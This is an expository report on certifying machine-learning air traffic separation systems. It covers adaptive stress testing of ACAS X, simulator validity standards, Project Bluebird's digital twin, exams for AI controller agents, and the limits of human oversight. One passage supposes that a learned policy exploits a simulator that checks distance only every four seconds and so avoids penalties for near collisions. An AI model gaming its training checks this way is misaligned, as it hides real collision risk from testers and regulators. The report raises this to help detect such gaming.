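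Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to sample more often can be difficult, and point to the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the choice over several rounds. The developer simulates a batch of encounters, picks out those that came closest to an NMAC, generates more like them and repeats. This method can also miss a kind of failure that never appears in the early rounds, so the developer should keep a reasonable share of ordinary encounters in the sample.

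### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing has a different purpose, which is to find the most likely way for a system to fail. The tester uses reinforcement learning, but to train an opponent instead of a pilot. At each step of a simulated encounter, the opponent chooses the random events, such as whether an aircraft starts to turn. Its score for the whole encounter is

sum of the logarithms of the events' probabilities + a bonus for an NMAC, or − the closest distance if there is none

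The distance term guides the search towards near misses, even before it has found an NMAC. The logarithms make likely events score higher. For example, a sequence loses 6.9 points for one manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but 13.8 points in total for three manoeuvres that each have a probability of 1 in 100. If both sequences lead to an NMAC, the search will favour the one with the single manoeuvre.

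*Adaptive Stress Testing* describes work by members of the ACAS X validation team, who used prototypes supplied by the FAA. They could not see inside the software, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator and observed what happened. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time.

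Several of these NMACs depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued its advice but before the pilots responded, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice, or suddenly climbed or descended towards an aircraft that was about to pass. The researchers judged many of these cases extremely unlikely in practice.

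The search also found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some of these revealed a more basic problem with ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In those cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

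A second version of the method searches for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting situations. They found 28 paths on which ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not, and 39 on which the reverse happened. Some of the 28 showed a drawback of ACAS X's waiting longer to alert, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

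None of these counts estimates how often a system fails. The search found NMACs in 18 per cent of two-aircraft encounters, but when engineers generated encounters at random from the same model, a later prototype had an NMAC in only about 0.017 per cent of them. The search is designed to produce failures and, unlike importance sampling, has no weights to correct for this. A search that finds no failures does not prove a system safe either, because it may have missed one. Developers should use stress testing to find faults and random or importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.

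Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) later used the method on flight management software, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, to look for inconsistencies in predicted flight paths. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. There is much less evidence about how well it works on learned separation policies. Brittain and colleagues say adaptive stress testing could be used to find such a policy's failures before deployment, but they did not apply it to their own policy, SACD-A.

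The search would be harder for separation. The ACAS X searches covered at most 50 steps with two or three aircraft, whereas ten minutes of traffic with 20 aircraft and a decision every four seconds involves 3,000 decisions. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, the search can also cause failures by selecting the random actions that lead to them. These failures are genuine, but the tester has to include the probability of those actions when judging how likely the failure is.

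### Where the simulator may be wrong

A search can find only failures that the simulator can represent. In the ACAS X study, the sensors had no noise and pilots always complied exactly five seconds after the first advisory. The search could therefore find failures caused by unusual flying, but not those caused by a poor position estimate or a pilot who took ten seconds to respond. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft per minute gains 125 ft in five seconds, so that extra delay alone can remove more than the 100 ft that separates a safe pass from an NMAC.

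Sensor errors matter in both training and testing. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a learned policy that controls the speed of small drones. The policy trained with accurate satellite positions and had almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) when positions were accurate. That result does not show that the policy is safe when satellite navigation is degraded, so the researchers study a runtime filter for those conditions.

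Adding noise helps only if the noise is realistic. Brittain and colleagues tested SACD-A with random errors, typically about 10 metres horizontally and 100 ft vertically. If a simulator draws a new error for every report, a policy can average the errors out. Averaging 100 independent reports typically cuts the error to a tenth of that in a single report. But a real satellite receiver can be wrong by the same amount for minutes, and averaging doesn't reduce that error.

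The same team also used a simple model of communication loss, in which each aircraft received information about its neighbours either for the whole flight or not at all. This shows how a policy copes when some aircraft are permanently unaware of the rest, but not what happens if an aircraft loses contact halfway through a manoeuvre that its neighbours are relying on it to finish.

Wind can create conflicts that a simulator without wind would never generate. Suppose two air taxis fly at 100 knots towards a crossing point. The first is 5 nautical miles away, and in still air the second would arrive 30 seconds after it. If a 20-knot wind blows across the first aircraft's path and directly behind the second, the second arrives about 9 seconds before the first. The policy may respond correctly to the change in speed, but tests in still air provide no evidence that it will.

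A learned policy can also learn to exploit a flaw in its simulator. For example, a simulator might check the distance between aircraft only once every four seconds. If two air taxis pass 400 ft apart in opposite directions, at a closing speed of 220 ft per second, they are within 500 ft for 2.7 seconds, so about a third of such passes would fall between checks and go unpenalised. Training would reward any behaviour that increases that share, and tests in the same simulator would miss the same NMACs.

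### What the credibility standards require

Engineers in other fields have rules for deciding whether to trust a simulation. One of the most general sets is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). NASA first developed it in response to a review that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Most of its 43 requirements are to record something, such as the model's assumptions, its known defects or the uncertainty of its results.

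Under the standard, developers state a model's intended use before they build it. After testing the model, they state its permissible uses, which depend on what the tests covered. Anyone who later wants to use the model compares the proposed use with the permissible ones. If the proposed use goes beyond them, the user must attach a warning to the results.

NASA also grades the evidence for a model on several factors. These are the levels for validation, which means comparing the model with reality. The examples are illustrations for an air-taxi simulator:

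| Level | Evidence | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient | An untested simulator |
| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound | Specialists accept its assumptions about routes, aircraft and pilots |
| 2 | Key results match data from a similar system | It reproduces helicopter traffic on the same routes |
| 3 | Key results match the real system in a representative environment | It reproduces trial flights by air taxis |
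| 4 | All results match the real system throughout its actual operating range | It reproduces regular service in all permitted weather and traffic |

Before air taxis fly, their simulators can reach level 2 at most. Level 4 requires data from the operations that the authority is being asked to approve. NASA lets each project set its own threshold but requires it to report any shortfall to decision-makers. An aviation authority that adopted the standard would therefore still have to specify which level is enough for separation.

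EASA's closest document, the proposed certification memorandum *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), is much narrower. It gives non-binding guidance on simulations that support structural approval of large aeroplanes, such as a calculation of how a wing bends, and addresses methods that divide a structure or a volume of air into small pieces. EASA notes that many of the memorandum's considerations would apply in other disciplines, but traffic simulators are outside its scope.

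Two other documents are more relevant to aviation. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) explains how applicants can use flight simulation to show that a helicopter meets European requirements, based on judgements of the simulation's influence, predictability and credibility. The UK regulation *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making* requires models used in airworthiness decisions to come from a credible source and suit their intended use. Both concern the aircraft itself, whereas a simulator for testing separation systems must also represent other traffic and the people who control it.

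None of these documents sets specific rules for using the same simulator to train a policy and to prove it safe. The closest guidance is in NASA's (2026) handbook to its standard, which advises engineers to validate an AI model with data independent of the training data. It also warns that training data can be "too clean", leaving the model unable to cope with noisy inputs. But this advice is mainly for AI that predicts how a real system will behave. Here, the simulator predicts the traffic, and the separation policy is the product under test.

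An authority could still apply NASA's reasoning by treating training a system and proving it safe as separate uses of a simulator, each with its own acceptance criteria. A simulator can be good enough for one but not the other. For example, unrealistically dense traffic may help a policy learn, but it gives the wrong failure rate. The developer would then have to justify using the same simulator for both.

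### Training in one simulator and testing in another

Testing in a second simulator is expensive, and different degrees of independence reveal different errors:

| Test | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios in the training simulator | Memorised traffic | Any flaw in the simulator |
| Different settings in the same simulator | Dependence on a particular wind or pilot delay | Coding errors and missing effects |
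| A simulator written by another team | Coding errors and one team's simplifications | Assumptions that both teams share |
| Comparison with flights | Shared assumptions | Failures too rare or dangerous to fly |

Brittain and colleagues trained and evaluated SACD-A in the same testbed, AAM-Gym, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms. For certification, it would be better to train in a fast, simple simulator and verify in a slower, more realistic one, with different people writing each. Training needs so much experience (2.36 billion recorded steps for SACD-A) that simulating realistic sensors and weather throughout may take too much computation. Verification can use far fewer runs, especially with importance sampling.

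Suppose a policy has a risk ratio of 0.10 in the training simulator and 0.25 in the verification simulator, and both results are precise. Some difference between the simulators affects safety. Until the developer finds it, the authority should rely on the worse figure, and the developer should not average the two. The cause may be an error in the verification simulator, which is one reason to validate it as carefully as the training simulator.

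If the developer keeps adjusting the policy after failed tests, the policy will eventually fit the second simulator's flaws too, and that simulator will no longer be an independent check. The authority can keep the final test secret and require a new comparison with flight data after several failed attempts.

### Checking predictions against flights

Flight data are most useful if the developer records the simulator's predictions before the flight. For each of 100 test encounters, the developer might state a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the closest distance between the aircraft. About 90 of the measured distances should fall within their ranges. If only 70 do, chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall, and the simulator's predictions are overconfident.

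The criterion for a match has to be strict enough to fail a bad simulator. Under NASA's standard, a favourable comparison requires at least that the uncertainty ranges around the simulated and measured averages overlap. A simulator that predicts an average of 800 ft, give or take 600, would meet that minimum if the average measured in flight were 300 ft, give or take 100. A developer could make a match more likely by reporting more uncertainty. NASA requires projects to record their own acceptance criteria, and for separation these should include a limit on how wide the predicted range may be.

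The developer also has to keep some flights for the final comparison. EASA's memorandum defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with experimental data, and treats it separately from validation. If engineers use all 100 flights to adjust the simulated pilots' response times, the simulator will naturally match those flights. They could instead calibrate it with 60 flights and test it on the other 40, preferably flown in different weather by different pilots.

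Checking position errors, response times and climb rates separately helps engineers find faults in the simulator, because two errors may cancel out in the overall result. For example, simulated pilots who respond too slowly in aircraft that climb too fast may produce the right distances in the test flights and the wrong ones elsewhere. Unscripted flights are also useful. According to Katz and colleagues, the first airline trial of TCAS in ordinary service revealed surveillance problems and led engineers to raise the altitude below which some alerts are suppressed.

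NASA's handbook suggests that commercial aviation can reduce the risk of relying on models through hours of flight testing in the operational environment. This works for events that happen often enough to be counted during testing. If the simulator predicts 10 losses of well clear in a trial of 10,000 flight hours and 25 occur, the simulator is almost certainly wrong. If 11 occur, the developer has some evidence that the simulator represents ordinary conflicts correctly, but no direct evidence about what share of losses of well clear become NMACs. The developer should vary that share in the simulator, along with pilot delays and sensor errors, and report whether the policy still meets its requirement when these are worse than expected.

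## Moving from simulation to live operation

Fast simulations test the software on its own. Before using it with live traffic, a developer also has to find out whether it copes with real data, whether people can work with it, and whether they notice when it is wrong. A cautious developer would go through these steps in order and stop if the evidence is bad:

| Step | What it adds | Reason to stop |
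|---|---|---|
| Simulation with people | Specialists' judgement of the software's decisions, at real speed | Unsafe technique, even if no aircraft come too close |
| Shadow running | Behaviour on live data, with no effect on aircraft | Dangerous proposals, or failures when data are late or missing |
| Advice | Effect on people's decisions and workload | People miss more conflicts with the advice than without it |
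| Limited authority | Response of real aircraft and neighbouring controllers | People cannot take over in time |
| Full authority | Rare failures over long service | More incidents than the safety assessment allows |

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (which runs the UK's en route air traffic control), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has published detailed results for the first step. According to sUAS News' *Project Bluebird* (2021), the project originally aimed to build an AI system that would control a section of airspace in live trials. The plan has since become more modest, and NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes software agents that might one day advise controllers.

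### A digital copy of London's upper airspace

Bluebird tests its agents in a digital twin, a software model that uses data from the real system it represents. The twin covers the en route airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, from 19,500 to 66,000 ft. The researchers built it with records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, along with flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather data.

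*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* explains how an agent takes over a sector. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When one enters the agent's sector, the twin starts to simulate its motion, and the agent can tell it to turn, climb, descend or change speed. The agent receives the forecast wind but not the "true" wind that moves the aircraft, and simulated pilots can respond late.

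The twin also varies how aircraft climb and descend, using a machine-learning model fitted to past flights. This matters because even a good single prediction can be badly wrong. In a test on one week of traffic, the twin's most likely prediction of a Boeing 737-800's descent rate was wrong by 566 ft per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. An error of 566 ft per minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 ft from its predicted height, which is more than the 1,000 ft of vertical separation that controllers need between aircraft.

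The twin simplifies the busy airspace below, where aircraft climb out of and descend into London's airports. It doesn't capture differences between aircraft of the same type, and researchers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but they do not yet claim to have shown it. Regulators have no complete standard for such a twin, and it is unclear whether they should assess the twin and the agent separately or together.

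NATS already uses the technology to assess people applying to become controllers. This is a sensible early use because a flaw in the twin might lead to a poor hiring decision but could not put two aircraft on a collision course.

### Testing agents like trainee controllers

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the assessment from the first course at NATS's training college. The five-month course follows requirements set by the UK regulator. Trainees practise on about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector, then take an exam on exercises they have not seen. The researchers also hid the exam exercises from the agents.

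Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises. Instructors watched, graded the agent on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. A certified assessor then reviewed the reports and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass. The researchers assessed safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees must also master.

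To test whether instructors could grade a machine consistently, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 replays, some from trainees and others from agents. One measure of their agreement, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.64. That is far better than chance, but instructors still disagreed often enough to justify a second review. They were about as consistent when grading machines as when grading people.

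The researchers also checked that the twin reproduced the college's own simulator. They accepted an aircraft's simulated path if it stayed within 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 ft vertically of the original, and at least 92 per cent of aircraft in each exercise did. Staff checked the rest by hand for conflicts that the differences might have created or removed. The limits are generous, since two 2.5-mile errors in opposite directions could use up the entire 5-mile separation minimum, but the average horizontal errors were about a quarter of a mile or less.

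Neither of the agents tested was a learned function. Hawk follows written rules based on interviews with experts and training materials, while Falcon uses an optimisation program to search for efficient routes. The table shows which skills the assessor finally judged satisfactory:

| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
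| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft did not reach the level agreed with the next sector and found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level.

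The safety grades are more surprising, because the assessors reported no losses of separation by either agent. They marked the agents down for failing to "ensure" separation. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another's level, and an agent predicts that it will pass 7 miles behind. If the agent lets the climb continue, planning to step in if necessary, a radio failure could prevent it from doing so. A careful controller would stop the climb 1,000 ft below the other aircraft until they had passed. The assessors recorded six such failures by Hawk and one unsafe instruction.

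A test that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score. Developers of learned policies could test for this weakness in their own simulations by switching the policy off at random moments and counting how many aircraft then lose separation.

The exam also tested whether the agents could keep up with real time. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it would respond quickly enough. It then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes the failure to a lack of processing power, not the agent's logic. He may be right, but an agent isn't ready for live operation until it can plan well in real time.

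### Whether a human exam suits a machine

An agent that passed this exam would still not be equal to a licensed controller. Trainees take the exam after five months of training, and Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* gives the full training time as three years.

The exam is also very short. If an agent has no losses of separation in three half-hour exercises, an authority can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent would average fewer than two losses per hour. The college can rely on a short exam for people because instructors know how people learn. A trainee who can explain and resolve a crossing conflict at 30,000 ft will almost certainly manage a similar one at 32,000 ft. A neural network might not, and it may make mistakes that no examiner would think to look for.

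An agent's errors could also spread more widely than a controller's. A controller's bad habit affects one sector at a time, and colleagues may notice it. If NATS installed the same agent in ten sectors, any flaw would be present in all ten, and the agents might all fail in the same weather.

Still, the exam measures something that simulation metrics have missed, and it lets experts judge very different kinds of agent by the same standard. It makes sense as a minimum requirement, because an agent that a college instructor would fail should not move on to live traffic. Agents that pass still need large-scale testing, which is not required of trainees. Retests should use new exercises, because developers learn from the reports on the old ones.

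### Shadowing live traffic

In shadow running, an agent receives live data and decides what it would do, but its instructions never reach a pilot. Bluebird rehearsed this with recorded traffic. Karp and Iannotta describe a trial in which an agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 ft over London, while human controllers handled the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance, and their comments helped developers correct unrealistic details in the twin. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

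The team planned the live version for 2026. An agent would receive the same information as the controllers in the operations room and instruct digital aircraft in the twin, so researchers could compare its decisions with the controllers'. Data would flow only out of the operational system, and Cannon told Karp and Iannotta there would be "no way in". The equipment was due to be ready by Easter 2025, but in January 2026 Keane and colleagues wrote that the twin's ability to handle live data was still in development. No result had appeared by early December.

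Shadow running exposes problems that clean simulated data can leave out, such as a late radar update or a flight plan with a missing waypoint. It can also cover a lot of traffic without risk. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent makes a dangerous proposal less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours without any such proposal. If the agent shadows ten sectors around the clock, that takes about 125 days.

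But the real traffic does not follow the agent's instructions. Suppose the agent turns an aircraft at 10:00, while the controller leaves it on course and climbs another one at 10:02. From then on, the traffic in the twin differs from the real traffic. Researchers can reset the twin to the real positions every few minutes, which tests individual decisions but not their later effects. If they let it run on instead, the results depend on the simulator again. Aircraft in neighbouring sectors also keep following their real paths, and the controllers there cannot react if the agent hands over an aircraft at an unexpected place.

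Many conflicts have several good solutions, so a disagreement is not necessarily a mistake. Specialists should judge both solutions without knowing which came from the agent.

### Advising controllers

Once an agent gives advice, its safety depends on what people do with that advice. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents Hawk and Falcon. The display marked which other aircraft each agent considered relevant to the one it was handling. It also showed Falcon's complete plan, whereas Hawk decides only on the next instruction.

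The display helped controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. The controllers called this speed "basically nothing", since it closes the gap by only one nautical mile every five minutes. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own route. They found Falcon's plans useful but harder to interpret because there was so much to take in.

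Understanding the agents did not make the controllers trust them. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good air traffic control, and lost confidence when they saw the agents repeat a mistake. That is the right reaction to an imperfect agent. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers who watched the agents, so they don't show how advice would affect someone who is busy directing traffic.

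MAHALO, a project in SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, ran simulations with controllers that varied how closely machine-learning advice matched a controller's own way of resolving conflicts, and how much the display explained. Both could affect whether controllers accept the advice, but a high acceptance rate is not enough to show that the advice is good. Controllers may accept familiar-looking advice too readily, or accept everything because they are too busy to check.

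A better trial would have the same controllers handle comparable traffic with and without the tool. Researchers would measure workload, acceptance and how many conflicts the controllers detected themselves, and would deliberately include some wrong advice. If controllers feel less busy but miss more conflicts, the developer should stop there and redesign the tool.

*Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US transportation secretary expects AI to start by giving controllers information, not by making operational decisions.

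### Giving the software authority

With limited authority, the software acts by itself within set bounds. It might change the speed of cruising aircraft by up to 20 knots in one quiet sector, while a controller watches and can cancel the change. This stage would be the first test of how real pilots and neighbouring controllers respond to its instructions. The bounds should be narrow enough that a controller can still correct the worst permitted instruction.

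Collision avoidance on drones reaches this step sooner, because a remote pilot may respond too slowly or lose the radio link. In late 2014, NASA, the FAA and the manufacturer General Atomics flew an early version of ACAS Xu on Ikhana, a large NASA drone. The drone manoeuvred automatically to avoid other aircraft in planned encounters.

Such a flight tests the whole chain from sensors to autopilot, including delays that a simulator may leave out. Like the ACAS Xa flights, it cannot measure collision risk, and it provides little evidence about separation planned minutes ahead.

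Nobody has shown that an agent can safely take full control of a busy sector. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between EASA's levels 2 and 3, because the agents can choose and carry out actions while people keep some power to override them. This rating applies to their work in the twin and does not mean they are ready to control real aircraft. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller would "rightly" take a very long time to regulate and bring into operation. The team therefore plans to look at more realistic uses in the short and medium term.

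### Whether a human in the loop makes certification easier

Software sometimes needs less evidence if a person can reject or override its output, as developers often argue. The FAA could accept a low assurance level for Collins's cruising-altitude adviser because the pilot has time to consider each recommendation. But EASA wants a "clear and workable" human role, which includes training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover, so a developer has to show that the person can do the job.

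The first constraint is that a controller with the authority to override an agent may not have time to do so. Suppose an agent wrongly turns an aircraft towards another at the same level, 30 nautical miles away. Each flies at 450 knots, so they close at 15 miles per minute and will be less than 5 miles apart after 100 seconds. If the controller takes 30 seconds to notice and 20 to find a solution, the radio exchange takes 15, and the pilot and aircraft need 45 to respond, the correction takes 110 seconds and comes 10 seconds too late. If the agent had needed the controller's approval first, the aircraft would not have turned.

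Requiring controllers to approve the software's proposals does not help if they approve without checking. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and a controller receives 200 per shift, a wrong one appears about once every five shifts. Controllers find it hard to stay alert for something that rare, especially after a week of correct proposals. EASA also warns that people may trust such systems too little, and so ignore good advice or waste time checking it.

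A developer can measure how many errors people catch. Suppose controllers catch 36 of 40 mistakes planted in a trial. That is 90 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as low as 77 per cent. At 77 per cent, human checking reduces the number of harmful errors by a factor of about four. The acceptable rate for a major failure on a large aeroplane is 100 times that for a hazardous one, and controllers would have to catch about 99 per cent of mistakes to achieve a hundredfold reduction. They would probably catch a smaller share in service than in the trial, where mistakes were more common.

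Controllers' skills are also likely to fade. If an agent resolves 38 of 40 conflicts in a shift, the controller practises on only two, yet must take over all the traffic when the agent fails. Controllers would need regular sessions without the software, and the control centre would have to limit traffic to what they can handle alone. That limit would remove much of the capacity the software was supposed to add.

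Oversight also involves more than one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes air traffic control as the work of teams of controllers, supported by supervisors and shared tools. A supervisor might notice that several sectors are receiving the same odd advice, but cannot check every instruction in time.

Relying on human oversight means that less evidence is needed about the software but more is needed about the people overseeing it, which may be just as hard to collect. Oversight is a good argument for a lower software assurance level when those people have time, independent information and a safe alternative, but a weak one when they have to correct the system within seconds.

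The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also wants AI certified to the same standards as other aviation systems and considers "black box" systems unsuitable. Under that policy, machine-learning separation software could only give advice, and it would need equally strong evidence for certification even with a pilot or controller making the decisions.

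The American controllers' union, which had no part in developing SMART, wants to be involved earlier. That would also be useful, because controllers can identify errors that developers overlook, as they did with Hawk.

Strictly requiring human approval could reduce safety if software eventually proves safer than people at a particular task. Crews already follow collision avoidance advice over a controller's instructions because experience and analysis have shown that this is safer. Authorities could require human approval for separation decisions by default and relax the requirement only for tasks where trials show that it does more harm than good.

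### Monitoring and changing an approved system

Approval is based on evidence about past or simulated traffic, but traffic changes as airlines buy new aircraft, airspace designers move routes and pilots adopt new procedures. The system's performance can then deteriorate even though its software has not changed, a problem known as drift. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules would require organisations to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

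One indicator could be how often controllers reject the system's proposals. Suppose they normally reject about 100 of 2,000 a month. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 130, so 140 rejections should trigger an investigation. A fall to 60 should too, because the proposals may have improved or the controllers may have stopped checking them. To find out which, the control centre would need specialists to review a random sample of accepted proposals.

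Monitoring should also cover the inputs. If a new aircraft type climbs faster than any in the training data, the operator can restrict the software's use before anything goes wrong. Waiting for losses of separation would be too slow, since a good system produces very few.

When something goes wrong, investigators need the data the software received, the version in use, its output and what the person did. Reports should include wrong advice that a controller caught, because nobody may catch it next time. People report their own mistakes more willingly if they don't expect punishment, and the European Cockpit Association wants pilots' operational data protected from punitive and commercial use. If several centres use the same model, each needs to hear about the others' incidents quickly.

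Because EASA's proposal rules out learning in operation, developers would retrain a system offline and release each update through a controlled, documented process. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a developer cannot test only the behaviour it meant to change. A reasonable division of the evidence would be:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and performance requirement | Keep if the function and its use are the same |
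| Checks on data, scenarios and reward | Repeat for everything that changed |
| Simulation tests, stress tests and proofs | Repeat in full, with some new scenarios |
| Tests on the operational computer | Repeat |
| Simulation with controllers or pilots | Repeat if the advice differs noticeably in style or timing |
| Shadow running | Repeat alongside the approved version |

The developer should compare the two versions case by case as well as on average. Suppose the old version fails in 20 of 1,000 test scenarios and the new one in 15. Those 15 failures may all be in scenarios that the old version handled correctly, where controllers have learned to trust the system. The developer would have to investigate them before release. The control centre should also keep the old version ready to reinstall, and make sure its controllers can manage the traffic without either version.
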